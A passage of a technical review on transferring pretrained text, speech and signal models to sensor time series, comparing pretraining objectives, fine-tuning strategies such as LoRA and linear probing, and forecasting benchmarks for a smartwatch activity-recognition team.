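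- **Continuation** hides the last 50 steps and leaves the first 50 visible.
- **Same-person reconstruction** hides a whole window and leaves other windows from the same person visible.

The network predicts all 50 steps of a continuation together and attends in both directions, so the task resembles forecasting but differs from the autoregressive objective. On new patients, the network explained 90 percent of the variation in hidden gaps and 85 percent in hidden continuations. This fits the prediction that context on both sides makes the task easier, though the two tests also hide different amounts of data.

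To see what each objective contributed, Dey and Paez-Granados removed one at a time, froze the network and trained a small model on its output. One test was to tell two types of paralysis apart, and another was to estimate the force of the foot on the ground, here along one of three axes.

| Objectives used | F1, type of paralysis | Correlation, ground force | Error, ground force |
|---|---|---|---|
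| All three | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.202 |
| Without gap filling | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.199 |
| Without continuation | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.200 |
| Without same-person reconstruction | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.246 |

Removing the continuation objective left the force estimates unchanged, so these results don't support the paper's conclusion that learning to continue a signal is essential for estimating continuous quantities such as force. Removing gap filling also made little difference on this axis, though it lowered the correlation on another from 0.71 to 0.65. Only removing same-person reconstruction had a clear effect, raising the error by 22 percent. Either of the other two objectives may be enough, but the study includes no version trained with only one of them.

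With only ten test patients, the classification scores are too uncertain to rank the pretraining objectives. The comparison also doesn't include a network trained from scratch on the final tasks, so it doesn't show whether pretraining helped.

### Turning classification into next-token prediction

InstructTime turns classification into text completion to fit the source model, GPT-2. GPT-2 receives a written instruction, facts such as the person's age, and the signal's codebook tokens, and completes the text with a sentence that contains the label. The table compares InstructTime's accuracy with that of GPT-2 with an ordinary classification layer and that of TimeMAE, which was pretrained on signals alone with a masked objective.

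| Version | Sleep | Heart | Activity | Machine faults | Whale calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 with a classification layer | 76.89 | 22.53 | 89.73 | 94.89 | 75.54 |
| InstructTime, no pretraining across fields | 82.83 | 37.40 | 90.19 | 98.13 | 74.82 |
| InstructTime, pretrained on signal tokens without text | 77.48 | 16.75 | 86.97 | 89.37 | 74.92 |
| InstructTime, pretrained on signal tokens with text | 84.52 | 41.21 | 92.98 | 99.01 | 75.99 |
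| TimeMAE | 82.48 | 25.46 | 92.94 | 98.78 | 76.90 |

Writing the label as text beat the classification layer on four of the five datasets, even without pretraining across fields. However, the version with the classification layer also took patches instead of codebook tokens as input and received no written facts. On the activity data, where written facts probably add little, the difference was only half a point.

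Autoregressive pretraining across the five fields raised accuracy by 0.9 to 3.8 points. All these versions start from GPT-2's text weights, so the gain measures the value of signal pretraining but not of the text weights. Without a masked version for comparison, it is also unclear whether the autoregressive objective was responsible. On activity data, TimeMAE did as well with a masked objective and without text pretraining.

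In a separate ablation, Cheng and colleagues report much larger gains from autoregressive pretraining, including 9.6 points on activity data. But the scores in the "without pretraining" row are identical to those they report elsewhere for a version with neither pretraining nor fine-tuning on the target dataset, while the "with pretraining" row matches the fine-tuned version. When both versions are fine-tuned, pretraining adds 2.8 points on activity data. Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2026) repeat the same comparison in *InstructTime++*.

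Pretraining on signal tokens without the surrounding text was worse than no pretraining across fields on four of the five datasets, which is hard to explain if the benefit came from learning how signals continue. The text may also have contained the activity labels. Without fine-tuning on the target dataset, the model names activities with 90 percent accuracy, which it could hardly do unless the pretraining sequences included those labels. If so, part of what the papers call self-supervised pretraining is ordinary training on labels.

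Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on labelled examples from two datasets absent from pretraining, so these tests are not zero-shot. Signal pretraining raised accuracy from 88.96 to 95.96 percent on epilepsy recordings and from 80.45 to 92.37 percent on spoken Arabic digits. These gains of 7 and 12 points are larger than any on the five fields included in pretraining. The epilepsy data are not entirely new to the model, because they measure brain activity and the pretraining data included brain recordings from sleep.

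InstructTime++ replaces GPT-2 with Qwen3 and adds written descriptions of the signal, generated from statistics and from a picture of the curve. It improved accuracy on the heart data from 41.21 to 46.93 percent, but scored 92.57 percent on the activity data, slightly below the original. In a comparison without signal pretraining, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion weights beat GPT-2 on all five datasets, and the versions with 1.7 and 4 billion weights did not consistently do better than the smaller one. GPT-2 and the Qwen3 models are all autoregressive.

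### Converting weights to the other objective

Recent work on text suggests that weights pretrained with one objective can be reused with another, which would let the team choose its source model and its signal objective separately. In *PreDiff-LM*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to fill in hidden words, varying the hidden share from a few words to nearly all. The perplexity of its generated text (lower is better) fell below 50 after 8,000 training steps, whereas a masked model trained from scratch needed about 350,000. The from-scratch model had less than a third as many weights and its own training recipe, so the 44-fold difference does not isolate the effect of the copied weights.

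The conversion depended on retraining the backbone. When Yao and colleagues froze it, perplexity was 149 points higher after 10,000 steps. Even with retraining, the converted model had a higher perplexity (28.7) than a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same data with its original objective (18.9).

The experiment also separates the objective from the direction of attention, which most comparisons change together. GPT-2's attention is causal, so each token can draw only on earlier ones. With the same weights, data and masked objective, perplexity was 34.1 when attention was two-way everywhere and 28.7 when it was causal within the prompt and two-way only among the words to be filled in. For the watch, the equivalent would be causal attention within a written description and two-way attention among the signal tokens.

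GPT-2 predicts token 5 at position 4, while a masked model predicts it at position 5. *Unifusion* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore shifts GPT-2's outputs by one position, and gradually lets the model attend to later tokens during training. Its training objective corrupts text by replacing words with random ones instead of a mask marker. Training GPT-2 directly on this objective worked about as well as training it on masked prediction first. Training on random words first and then on masks produced clearly worse text.

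The conversion setup mattered mostly early in training. Treating GPT-2's output as a direct prediction of the original word gave a 49 percent lower loss over the first 2,000 updates than the alternative, which caught up after about 10,000 updates. A small project might stop training before then, so the choice could still matter.

These results all come from text, where the converted model still uses the vocabulary it was pretrained on. Converting GPT-2 to masked prediction on accelerometer tokens changes both the objective and the data, so it could lose more of the benefit of pretraining. The text results make the conversion reasonable to try, but they don't predict a gain on signals.

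### What else changes with the objective

Besides the source domain, the direction of attention and the amount of training can differ along with the objective.

The effects of attention type and training objective are hard to separate, because autoregressive training needs causal attention. With bidirectional attention, the network could copy the next token from the input. Masked training works with either type, so a team can measure the effect of attention by training masked models with each type from the same weights, much as Yao and colleagues did.

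Autoregressive pretraining also makes more predictions in each pass over the same data. On the watch's 20-token window, it makes 19 next-token predictions, while masked pretraining makes three if it hides 15 percent of tokens, or nine if it hides 45 percent. After the same number of passes, a masked model may therefore have trained less, which could be why the small masked transformer in the CrossTimeNet comparison did so badly.

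### Which combinations researchers have tested

The table places the main studies by source domain and source objective. The last column shows what each one offers as a from-scratch control.

| Source domain | Source objective | Studies and tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Autoregressive | Roger and colleagues, Qiu and colleagues: forecasting | Same network, random weights, trained |
| Text | Autoregressive | Zheng and colleagues: classification and other tasks | Same network, random weights, mostly frozen |
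| Text | Autoregressive | InstructTime, InstructTime++: classification | None for the text weights |
| Text | Masked | CrossTimeNet: classification, forecasting | Same network, random weights |
| Text | Mixed, T5 | Riachi and colleagues, *Chronos*: forecasting | Same network, random weights, trained |
| Speech | Autoregressive | None | None |
| Speech | Masked | Fiedler and colleagues: decoding attempted speech | Same network, random weights, trained |
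| Speech | Masked | Narain and colleagues, Simon and Chetouani: classification | Other networks only |
| Signals | Autoregressive | *Hypnos*: sleep classification | Other networks trained from scratch |
| Signals | Masked | *Hypnos* variant, PathoFM: classification, force estimates | Other networks, or other objectives |

The largest gap in the evidence is for autoregressive speech models. Whisper comes closest because its decoder writes transcripts token by token, and it did much better than HuBERT on the stress data of Phukan and colleagues. However, people supplied the transcripts Whisper was trained on, and the study did not include a randomly initialized copy of the network. Evidence is also missing for text and speech models whose objective changes between source training and signal pretraining. Adding two runs to the CrossTimeNet comparison would fill this second gap for text.

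The studies provide the least evidence on what the watch team needs. Those with well-matched controls mostly test forecasting. Among those on classification, CrossTimeNet's activity test probably involves new people, but none of the text or speech studies in the table tests on a device excluded from training.

*Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (2025) makes a complete comparison of the two objectives on text. It trains models with next-token prediction, masked prediction, or next-token prediction followed by masked prediction, and gives every model the same samples in the same order. It runs this comparison both from random weights and from an existing model.

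The watch team could run a smaller version with four pretraining runs on unlabelled recordings, using each objective to train a 12-layer network once from GPT-2's weights and once from random weights. All four runs should use the same tokens, total number of predicted tokens and classifier, and the team should score them on new people wearing the new watch. If the two objectives performed equally well, as they did in *Hypnos*, the team could choose on other grounds. For instance, an autoregressive model can process readings as they arrive, while a masked one can fill gaps left by a loose strap.

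## Which weights to train and what the pretrained ones supply

Once the watch team has a backbone, it can train only the new input and output layers, add LoRA, or train everything. These options fit very different numbers of parameters to the same data. The table assumes a 12-layer GPT-2, half-second patches, an output layer that takes the average embedding as input, and 3,000 labelled windows.

| What the team trains | Trained weights | Per labelled window |
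|---|---|---|
| Input and output layers | 120,000 | 40 |
| Input and output layers, layer normalisation | 157,000 | 52 |
| Input and output layers, rank-8 LoRA on attention | 710,000 | 237 |
| Everything | 124 million | 41,000 |

Training fewer weights leaves less room to memorise the volunteers, but also less room to adapt a network that has only ever processed text.

### An early test with a frozen language model

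GPT4TS, a 2023 forecasting model, took its approach of freezing most of the pretrained network from *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines* (Lu, Abbeel and colleagues, 2021). Lu and colleagues froze GPT-2's attention layers and its feedforward layers, which transform each token separately. They trained the rest, which was 0.086 percent of the network on one image task. The tasks, none of which involved ordinary text, were recalling strings of bits, evaluating nested list operations, recognising images and predicting how proteins fold. The protein test held out whole evolutionary groups, so it was a kind of out-of-distribution test.

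Lu and colleagues compared the text-pretrained weights with two frozen random networks. One used GPT-2's default initialisation. The other had random weights with the same mean and spread as the pretrained ones in each layer, so it kept those statistics but not the learned values. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | Text weights, frozen | Random with text statistics, frozen | Default random, frozen | Transformer trained from scratch |
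|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit memory | 100 | 100 | 75.8 | 100 |
| List operations | 38.4 | 37.4 | 34.3 | 38 |
| Handwritten digits | 98.0 | 97.2 | 91.7 | 99.1 |
| Small photographs | 68.2 | 56.5 | 61.7 | 70.3 |
| Photographs, one grey pixel at a time | 38.6 | 33.1 | 36.1 | 42 |
| Protein folds | 12.7 | 11.0 | 9.3 | 9 |

Text weights beat default random weights on every task in the table, but on bit memory, list operations, digits and proteins, copying the statistics recovered between half and all of that gain. The detailed weights clearly mattered only on the photographs, where the copied statistics did worse than the default ones. The pixel-by-pixel task most resembles a sensor recording, since the network receives 1,024 brightness readings in a row. A three-layer transformer trained from scratch did better on this task than the frozen language model.

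Training the layer normalisation helped surprisingly much for so few weights. On the photographs, training the output layer alone gave 25 percent accuracy. Adding the layer normalisation raised this to 54 percent, then adding the input layer raised it to 60 and the position embeddings to 68. *Using Pre-trained LLMs for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting* (Wolff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a similar approach to forecast demand for an online retailer's products. Text models came close to a specialised forecaster but did not beat it when the layer normalisation and the layers around the backbone were trained.

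Training more of GPT-2 helped up to a point. When Lu and colleagues also trained the feedforward layers, accuracy on the photographs rose from 68.2 to 76.6 percent, and training the last attention layer as well raised it to 80.0. Training every layer reduced it to 32.9 percent. They kept the learning rate that suited 100,000 weights when they trained all 124 million, so the drop shows that this rate was wrong for the full model, and full training might still work with a different one.

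The frozen network underfit. On the pixel-by-pixel task, its training accuracy was 38.5 percent, almost the same as its test accuracy, while the three-layer transformer overfit, reaching 70 percent in training and 42 percent in testing. A team with few volunteers might prefer underfitting to overfitting, since unfreezing more layers is easier than recruiting more people.

### Four ways to adapt one text model

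Roger and colleagues (2026) adapted the 0.6-billion-weight Qwen3 to forecasting in four ways, training on the GIFT-Eval pretraining collection. Effective transfer here is a ratio of training steps, always measured against a randomly initialized network in which every weight trains. The other columns give CRPS (lower is better) after 128 steps, first for text-pretrained weights, then for random ones.

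| Trained weights | Effective transfer | CRPS, 1 step ahead | CRPS, 64 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 6.8 | 49.5 / 151.8 | 119.0 / 168.9 |
| LoRA on attention | 5.2 | 20.1 / 154.5 | 137.2 / 171.4 |
| LoRA on attention, input and output layers | 3.4 | 22.5 / 50.7 | 138.8 / 137.9 |
| Input and output layers | 2.3 | 59.6 / 111.6 | 141.5 / 141.3 |

*Language Pretraining Gives Structured Forecasters a Sequential Prior*, a workshop version of this work, concludes that LoRA on attention recovers most of the benefit of full training. The ratios support that, but the ranking of methods depends on the measure. Full training has the highest effective transfer, yet at step 128 both LoRA versions had less than half the one-step error of full training. Effective transfer is measured at a single target error, so the ranking can also change with the target. The experiments used learning rates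 from 0.0001 to 0.003, which may explain some of the differences between methods.

Training more weights did not reliably help. The third method had lower effective transfer than the second, although it trains the same weights plus the input and output layers. With LoRA alone, each bin kept the embedding of the text token whose place it took in Qwen3's vocabulary, and small changes to attention were enough to make use of these arbitrary embeddings.

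In the 64-step forecasts, however, text weights gave no advantage in either method that trained the input and output layers and kept the original backbone weights frozen.

### What the copied weights contain

Roger and colleagues propose that the speed-up occurs because next-word training already organises a network's internal states along directions that suit time series. Fine-tuning would then mainly select among these directions, so a low-rank change could be enough. Four experiments support this explanation to different degrees.

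The first looked for curves resembling time series in the network's response to ordinary text. It passed 1,920 Wikipedia passages of 512 tokens through the frozen Qwen3. For each token, it joined the embeddings from all 28 layers into a list of 28,672 numbers, and one linear layer reduced that list to a single value, so each passage became a curve of 512 points. Because no passage had a correct curve, training pulled each curve towards its closest match among 128 series sampled from a bank of 10,000 real ones, and penalised sets of curves that all had the same frequencies.

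After training, the 1,920 curves had 686 distinct closest matches among the real series. A network with random weights gave 54 distinct matches, and one with pretrained weights fed random tokens gave 4. The variety therefore depended on both the trained weights and meaningful text.

The resemblance was loose, though. On 1,000 new passages, the average squared distance to the closest of 10,000 real series was 0.72. Both curves have a variance of 1, so the distance equals 2 − 2r, where r is their correlation, and 0.72 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.64. The count of 54 is also doubtful, because an appendix table gives a distance for the random network's 200 best distinct matches. In that table, the random network's matches were still more than twice as far away as the pretrained network's (0.971 against 0.441). The experiment shows that a linear function of text states can trace curves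 like real series, but not that a fine-tuned forecaster uses those directions.

The second experiment used the curves to forecast. For each of 500 real series, Roger and colleagues took the first 256 values, found the closest match among 10,000 text-derived curves, and used the rest of that curve as the forecast. The average squared error was 1.91, 16 percent lower than the 2.27 from repeating the last observed value. But the text-derived forecast was better in only 37 percent of cases. Its average error was lower because of large gains on some series, typically where the level shifted or a trend continued. The series with the largest gain, where the text-derived forecast had an error of 0.42 and repeating the last value had 11.7, accounts for about 6 percent of the total improvement.

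Any large and varied collection of curves might work just as well. Roger and colleagues did not test this by retrieving from curves produced by a random network, from artificial random walks or from other real series, so we can't credit the result to language. Repeating the last value is also a weak baseline for series with a daily or weekly cycle.

The third experiment compared gradients across series. With all four training methods, they agreed from the first step when the network started from text weights, but only later when it started from random ones. Roger and colleagues infer that agreement is a prerequisite for learning, since the random network's loss fell only after it appeared. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't establish which causes which. A pretrained network could also show high agreement at the start because it makes the same large mistake on every series, such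 as favouring the wrong bins.

The fourth experiment tracked effective rank, a measure of how many directions the hidden states really use. If pᵢ is the share of the variance that lies along direction i, then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big)$$

Effective rank is 10 when variance is spread evenly over ten directions and 1 when it all lies along one. On time series, the random network's effective rank fell from about 440 to about 10 within 500 steps. The pretrained network's fell gradually from about 50 to about 27, while its middle layers gained rank. Roger and colleagues interpret this as reuse of existing structure. The two trained networks still represented five artificial waveforms similarly, with a similarity score between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 means the same up to rotation and scale.

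Fine-tuning also made the network much worse at predicting words, and its effective rank on text fell from about 165 to 25. A team that trains every weight and wants the backbone to use written descriptions should check that it still can.

All four experiments are observations or retrievals that leave the network unchanged. *Feature Geometry of Language Models Transfer Across Modalities to Time Series*, another workshop version, adds an experiment that disables one attention head and the feedforward block beside it in an early layer. This raised the loss on both periodic series and repetitive text, which is more direct evidence that the two tasks rely on the same components. The full paper calls its own version of this evidence preliminary.

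Roger and colleagues also suggest that their account explains why text weights help most when the data shift. They did not test this, since their test windows came from the collection they trained on. They also did not use Lu and colleagues' control, a random network with the pretrained weights' statistics, which would directly separate the effect of learned structure from that of those statistics.

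### Why training everything can hurt on new data

The method that adapts fastest to familiar data may be the wrong choice for data from a new watch. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) studied this problem on images by comparing full fine-tuning with training only the output layer (linear probing).

Their theory uses a network with two linear layers. A matrix B turns the input x into features, and an output layer v turns the features into a prediction vᵀBx. With the training inputs as the rows of X and their targets in Y, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

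$$\nabla_B L = -2\,v\,(Y - XB^{\top}v)^{\top}X$$

Training changes B only along directions in which the training inputs vary, as in the linear classifier of Cohen-Wang and colleagues. Training also changes v, which is a problem because v applies to every direction, including those in which B stays fixed.

In an invented example, pretraining has produced one feature, arm swing plus vibration, and the correct score is twice that feature. Vibration is always zero on the old watch. The feature's weights on swing and vibration, b₁ and b₂, both start at 1, and the new output weight v starts at 0.5.

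| Method | v | b₁ (swing) | b₂ (vibration) | Score per unit of swing | Score per unit of vibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Output layer only | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everything at once | 1.29 | 1.55 | 1 | 2 | 1.29 |
| Output layer, then everything | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Training everything at once raises both weights until they fit the old watch perfectly (1.29 × 1.55 = 2), so v reaches 1.29 instead of 2. The vibration weight does not change, so the vibration score on the new watch is 36 percent too low. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion. The remedy is to train the output layer first and then everything. In the example, v is already 2 when full training starts, so no weight needs to change.

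Kumar and colleagues prove that, as the pretrained features approach perfection, the OOD error of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. This holds at every point in training, so early stopping doesn't close the gap. The proof assumes that the shift brings inputs outside the range of the training data, and that the pretrained features suit both the training data and the shifted data.

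They then tested image models on ten shifts, such as from drawings to photographs. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Method | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Output layer only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Output layer, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts. Full fine-tuning did better on the other two, which were test sets built to replicate the original data closely. The two-step method matched or beat both alternatives on all ten, within the margin of error. When the researchers used the shifted data itself to choose when to stop training, full fine-tuning still reached 61.3 percent, against 67.1 for linear probing.

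Evidence for the mechanism is more mixed. In theory, full fine-tuning should change the features of familiar images more than those of shifted ones. On one dataset it did, but the difference was only about 11 percent, with an average change of 0.0188 for familiar images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The two-step method changed both by roughly a twentieth as much, which matches the theory more clearly.

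The need for good pretrained features matters most for the watch team, because a text backbone may not have them. When Kumar and colleagues used an older image model with weaker features, fine-tuning could beat linear probing under shift.

### Evidence from sensor signals

The closest test on signals is *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (Kokate, Truong and colleagues, 2026), which compared frozen and fully trained versions of five models pretrained on brain recordings. The comparison covered five datasets and several ways of matching electrodes to each model's input. In at least three of the datasets, the test data came from people absent from training. The fully trained version scored more than one percentage point below the frozen one in 28 of 109 combinations.

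Whether full training hurt performance depended heavily on the model. EEGPT did worse in 19 of 24 combinations, and its accuracy on one imagined-movement task fell from 53.6 to 34.0 percent. CBraMod improved in 19 of 25. BENDR improved in all 15, because its frozen version scored at chance. Kokate and colleagues attribute the declines to feature distortion, but they did not measure changes in the features or try the two-step method or LoRA. They also used one learning rate for all fully trained models, so a rate too high for EEGPT would explain its declines equally well.

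Other comparisons on brain recordings mostly favour full training. In *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025), full training gave the best results on most datasets across four models, and frozen backbones did much worse. LoRA was competitive for the models whose pretraining clearly beat training from scratch, but did poorly with the others. In *EEG-FM-Compass* (2026), full training of one model, LaBraM, beat linear probing in 19 of 25 paired comparisons, by a median of two points. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most pretrained models beat two specialised networks after full training, but only five frozen models beat the stronger of the two.

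Whether a frozen backbone is usable depends largely on what it was pretrained on. *LiteEMG-FM* (2026) trained only an output layer on frozen backbones to classify 49 hand gestures from muscle signals. Accuracy was 64.6 percent with a backbone pretrained on muscle signals and 23.0 percent with MOMENT, which was pretrained on general time series. A frozen text model would probably do worse than MOMENT, since text is even less like muscle signals. According to the paper, training all the weights on five to ten examples per gesture can make a model overfit the new user's data.

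In forecasting, the benefit of pretraining can depend on the amount of training data. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Lost in the Non-convex Loss Landscape*, fine-tuned Timer, a signal-pretrained forecaster, on eight standard datasets. With a quarter of the training data, the fully fine-tuned model beat the same network trained from scratch on all eight. With all the data, the network trained from scratch did better on six. On several datasets, the fine-tuned model's error was higher with more data, which suggests a problem with the fine-tuning recipe.

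The two-step method left Timer less accurate than it was without any fine-tuning. On hourly electrical transformer readings with 1 to 3 percent of the training data, its squared error was 0.88 after training the output layer and 0.72 after the full procedure, compared with 0.454 without fine-tuning. The method protects good features, but here it probably replaced an output layer that could already forecast with a new one that had too little data to match it.

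Zhang, Wang and Wang propose blending the pretrained weights with a small share of random ones before full training. This reduced Timer's error by about 3 percent on average compared with ordinary full training. A blend that was about 85 percent pretrained even improved forecasts on most datasets before any fine-tuning. The exact pretrained values therefore seem to matter less than one might expect.

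LoRA is a reasonable compromise for forecasting models. In *Multi-Scale Finetuning for Encoder-based Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), LoRA had lower error than training all the weights in 16 of 24 comparisons and higher error in six, though most of the differences were tiny. Training only the output layer was worse than training all the weights in 21. All of these tests used in-distribution data.

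### Why full training worked best for Qiu and colleagues

Qiu and colleagues trained forecasters on 55 datasets and found that training every weight of GPT-2 beat both LoRA and training only the position embeddings and layer normalisation. But *Context-Alignment* reports that full training did worse than mostly frozen training on two electricity-transformer datasets, both for GPT4TS and for its own method. The paper attributes this to the loss of general knowledge in the text weights.

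Differences in the amount and variety of training data could explain why these results disagree. Distortion happens in directions that the training data don't cover, and 55 datasets from ten fields cover far more directions than readings from one electrical transformer. The larger collection is also harder for a model with 124 million weights to memorise. The watch team has one device and a few dozen volunteers, so its situation is much closer to that of *Context-Alignment*.

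The result of Qiu and colleagues also holds only for their post-alignment models, in which signal patches enter the backbone directly. Their pre-alignment models, which kept GPT-2 frozen, had a lower squared error than the post-alignment models on six of the seven unseen datasets and nine of the ten familiar ones. Their average advantage was about 4 percent in both cases. If freezing helped by preventing feature distortion, the advantage should be larger on the unseen data. The two designs also turn signals into embeddings differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of freezing.

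*LLM4TS* (2023) applies the two-step method to a text-pretrained forecaster, citing the reasoning of Kumar and colleagues. Their theory assumes that the pretrained features already suit both the familiar and the shifted signals, which a team using a text backbone still needs to establish.

### A procedure for choosing

The team should decide how it will choose which weights to train before it trains anything. If Kumar and colleagues had chosen between full fine-tuning and linear probing by accuracy on familiar data, they would have picked full fine-tuning, which was seven points less accurate than linear probing on shifted data. The validation set should therefore contain people absent from training and, if possible, another device. With only one watch of its own, the team could use a public wrist dataset that shares some of its activities. It should not use data from the new watch to make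 the choice.

1. Train a small network from scratch, and the input and output layers without a backbone. These set the score to beat.
2. Freeze the text backbone and train the input and output layers with the layer normalisation. Repeat this with random weights that copy the text weights' statistics. If the two score the same, the text weights are supplying a sensible scale and little else.
3. Starting from the layers trained in step 2, add LoRA to the attention matrices.
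4. Starting again from step 2, train everything at a lower learning rate. Try at least three rates, since one poor rate can look like feature distortion.
5. Train the same large network fully from random weights, with its own search for a learning rate. This is the from-scratch control for every version above.

The team should keep the version with the fewest trained weights unless one with more trained weights does better on most of the validation volunteers. With a few dozen volunteers, a gain that comes from two or three of them does not justify training 124 million weights.

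Several signs suggest that a choice has failed:

| Sign | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Training and validation scores are both low and almost equal | Too few trained weights | Add LoRA, or unfreeze the feedforward layers |
| The frozen backbone scores at chance | Its features don't separate the activities | Full training, or no backbone |
| Accuracy rises on familiar people but falls below the frozen version on new ones | Distorted features or memorised volunteers | Train the output layer first, then use LoRA or a lower learning rate |
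| The loss jumps when attention layers start training | Learning rate too high | Lower it, or unfreeze only the last attention layer |
| A fine-tuned forecaster does worse than it did before training | A new output layer replaced a useful one | Keep the original output layer |
| More labelled data makes the model worse | Faulty training recipe | Compare with the from-scratch network at each data size |

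Memorising the volunteers and distorting the backbone's features produce the same drop in accuracy on new people, but the team can check for distortion directly. It can record the backbone's average embedding for each window before and after full training, then compare how far the embeddings moved for the old watch and for a different device. This comparison needs no activity labels. Distortion is the likelier explanation if the old watch's embeddings moved much further, and if training the output layer first both reduces the movement and restores accuracy.

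## Backbones pretrained on signals

Besides text, speech, or random weights, the watch team can use a backbone that another group has already trained on signals. In forecasting, such models are now so accurate and need so little compute that text weights add little. In activity recognition, the benefit depends on which signals the backbone was pretrained on and how closely they resemble the team's own.

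### Where the forecasting models stand

On GIFT-Eval, a forecast that repeats the last season scores 1, and lower scores are better. The table gives a selection of the leading scores as of 15 October 2026, as listed in *Timestral* (Petralia, Gavaudan and colleagues, 2026). The table's last three rows come from Zhang and colleagues, who built the universal tokeniser. Both groups report the same score for Chronos-2, so the rows are comparable.

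| Model | MASE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral, largest version (Mistral) | 0.658 | 0.446 |
| t0-gamma (The Forecasting Company) | 0.661 | 0.452 |
| TimesFM-3 (Google) | 0.667 | 0.456 |
| Toto 2.0, largest version (Datadog) | 0.696 | 0.476 |
| Chronos-2 (Amazon) | 0.698 | 0.485 |
| Moirai 2.0 (Salesforce) | 0.728 | 0.516 |
| PatchTST, a transformer trained from scratch | 0.849 | 0.587 |
| Original Chronos | 0.876 | 0.652 |
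| Original Moirai | 0.901 | 0.610 |

The leading model changes within weeks. Salesforce announced that Moirai 2.0 had the lowest MASE among models not trained on the test data, but 25 of the entries that Petralia and colleagues list now have a lower error. Google Research's *TimesFM-3* appeared on 31 August 2026 and led the September comparison in The Forecasting Company's *Introducing t0-beta* (2026). By mid-October, Timestral's MASE was 1.4 percent lower than that of TimesFM-3.

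The text-transfer studies mostly used older baselines. Qiu and colleagues compared their text-pretrained forecaster with Chronos and Moirai, whose original versions did worse on GIFT-Eval than a transformer trained from scratch. A text-pretrained model that narrowly beats the original Chronos would probably lose to Chronos's successor. Roger and colleagues included Chronos-2, which had about half the one-step error of their best text-pretrained model after 128 training steps.

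Text-pretrained weights do not appear to contribute to the current results. Timestral pretrains only on artificial series, then trains more briefly on a mix of real and artificial ones. Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, lists time-series collections, including Wikipedia page views, which are visit counts rather than article text. Petralia and colleagues also review how TiRex, Toto 2.0 and Chronos-2 were trained, and mention only real and artificial time series. Zhang and colleagues used the architecture of the text model Qwen3 but started from random weights. The starting weights of t0-gamma, Falcon-2.0 and Lingjiang2.0, which rank just behind Timestral by MASE, are less clear.

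A model with good average accuracy can still forecast some kinds of series poorly. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) scores models separately on eight structural categories of series. It ranks TimesFM-3 first in most of them, but in one category of medium-length forecasts TimesFM-3 had an error of 0.710, compared with 0.608 for Chronos-2. *Foundations without Fundamentals* (Stein, 2026) tested patterns that should be almost trivial to forecast, such as steady trends and regular cycles, and found that Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto often forecast them poorly. Fine-tuning Chronos-2 improved some patterns and made others worse. On real sensor data, the models made too little use of measurements that change before the target does.

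In *Evaluating time series foundation model claims*, Hyndman (2026) accepts that these models make forecasting easier to set up but not that they have generally improved accuracy, partly because studies often implement the statistical baselines badly. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, an automatic ARIMA model had a MASE of 1.074, worse than repeating the last season. A forecasting team should therefore tune a statistical model for its own series before relying on a leaderboard.

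### Why artificial series can replace real ones

Petralia and colleagues treat a pretrained forecaster as a network that guesses which process is generating a series and forecasts accordingly:

$$p(y_{\text{future}} \mid y_{\text{past}}) = \int p(y_{\text{future}} \mid y_{\text{past}}, f)\; p(f \mid y_{\text{past}})\, df$$

Here f is a process that could have produced the readings. The formula averages the forecasts of all such processes, weighting each by its probability given the past readings.

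The mix of series used in pretraining acts like a set of prior assumptions, and the designers can choose it. Suppose a series reads 3, 5, 7, 5, 3 and only two processes fit it, equally well: a repeating cycle, which gives 5 next, and a single pulse that keeps falling, which gives 1. If nine in ten such series in the pretraining data were cycles, the expected next value is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6. If only half were cycles, it is 3. According to Petralia and colleagues, a version of Chronos-2 trained without any real data did only slightly worse than the full model, so a shortage of real recordings is a weak reason to fall back on text-pretrained weights for forecasting.

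The training objective has also moved beyond plain next-token prediction. Toto 2.0 and TimesFM-3 hide several consecutive patches and learn to forecast all of them, which trains the network to forecast further ahead. However, later forecasts in the same sequence then can't use the hidden readings. Timestral instead gives each patch two tokens. One holds the readings, which later forecasts can use, and the other is an empty slot where the network forecasts the patch from earlier ones. This roughly doubles the number of tokens in training. Petralia and colleagues do not test the design separately from the artificial data, so the design's contribution is uncertain.

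These models also need little computing power. The smallest Timestral has 5 million weights and a MASE of 0.705, close to that of Chronos-2, and makes a forecast in 17 milliseconds on a server CPU. The Qwen3 model that Roger and colleagues adapted has more than 100 times as many weights. For a company, licences may matter more than computing requirements, since TimesFM-3's weights are released under a non-commercial licence.

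### Good forecasters can be poor activity classifiers

Chen, Pillai and colleagues (*Learning Transferable Sensor Models via Language-Informed Pretraining*, 2026) tested whether signal-pretrained features carry over to classification. For each of 11 sensor datasets, they froze each model and trained one linear layer on its features, using the dataset's labels. They had not pretrained their own model, SLIP, on any of the 11. The table gives accuracy in percent for two activity datasets and the average over all 11.

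| Model | UCI-HAR | WISDM | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sundial, forecasting | 58.9 | 81.3 | 66.2 |
| Chronos-2, forecasting | 80.5 | 75.0 | 69.7 |
| Original Chronos, forecasting | 81.8 | 80.3 | 71.4 |
| MOMENT, general time series | 72.7 | 70.0 | 70.0 |
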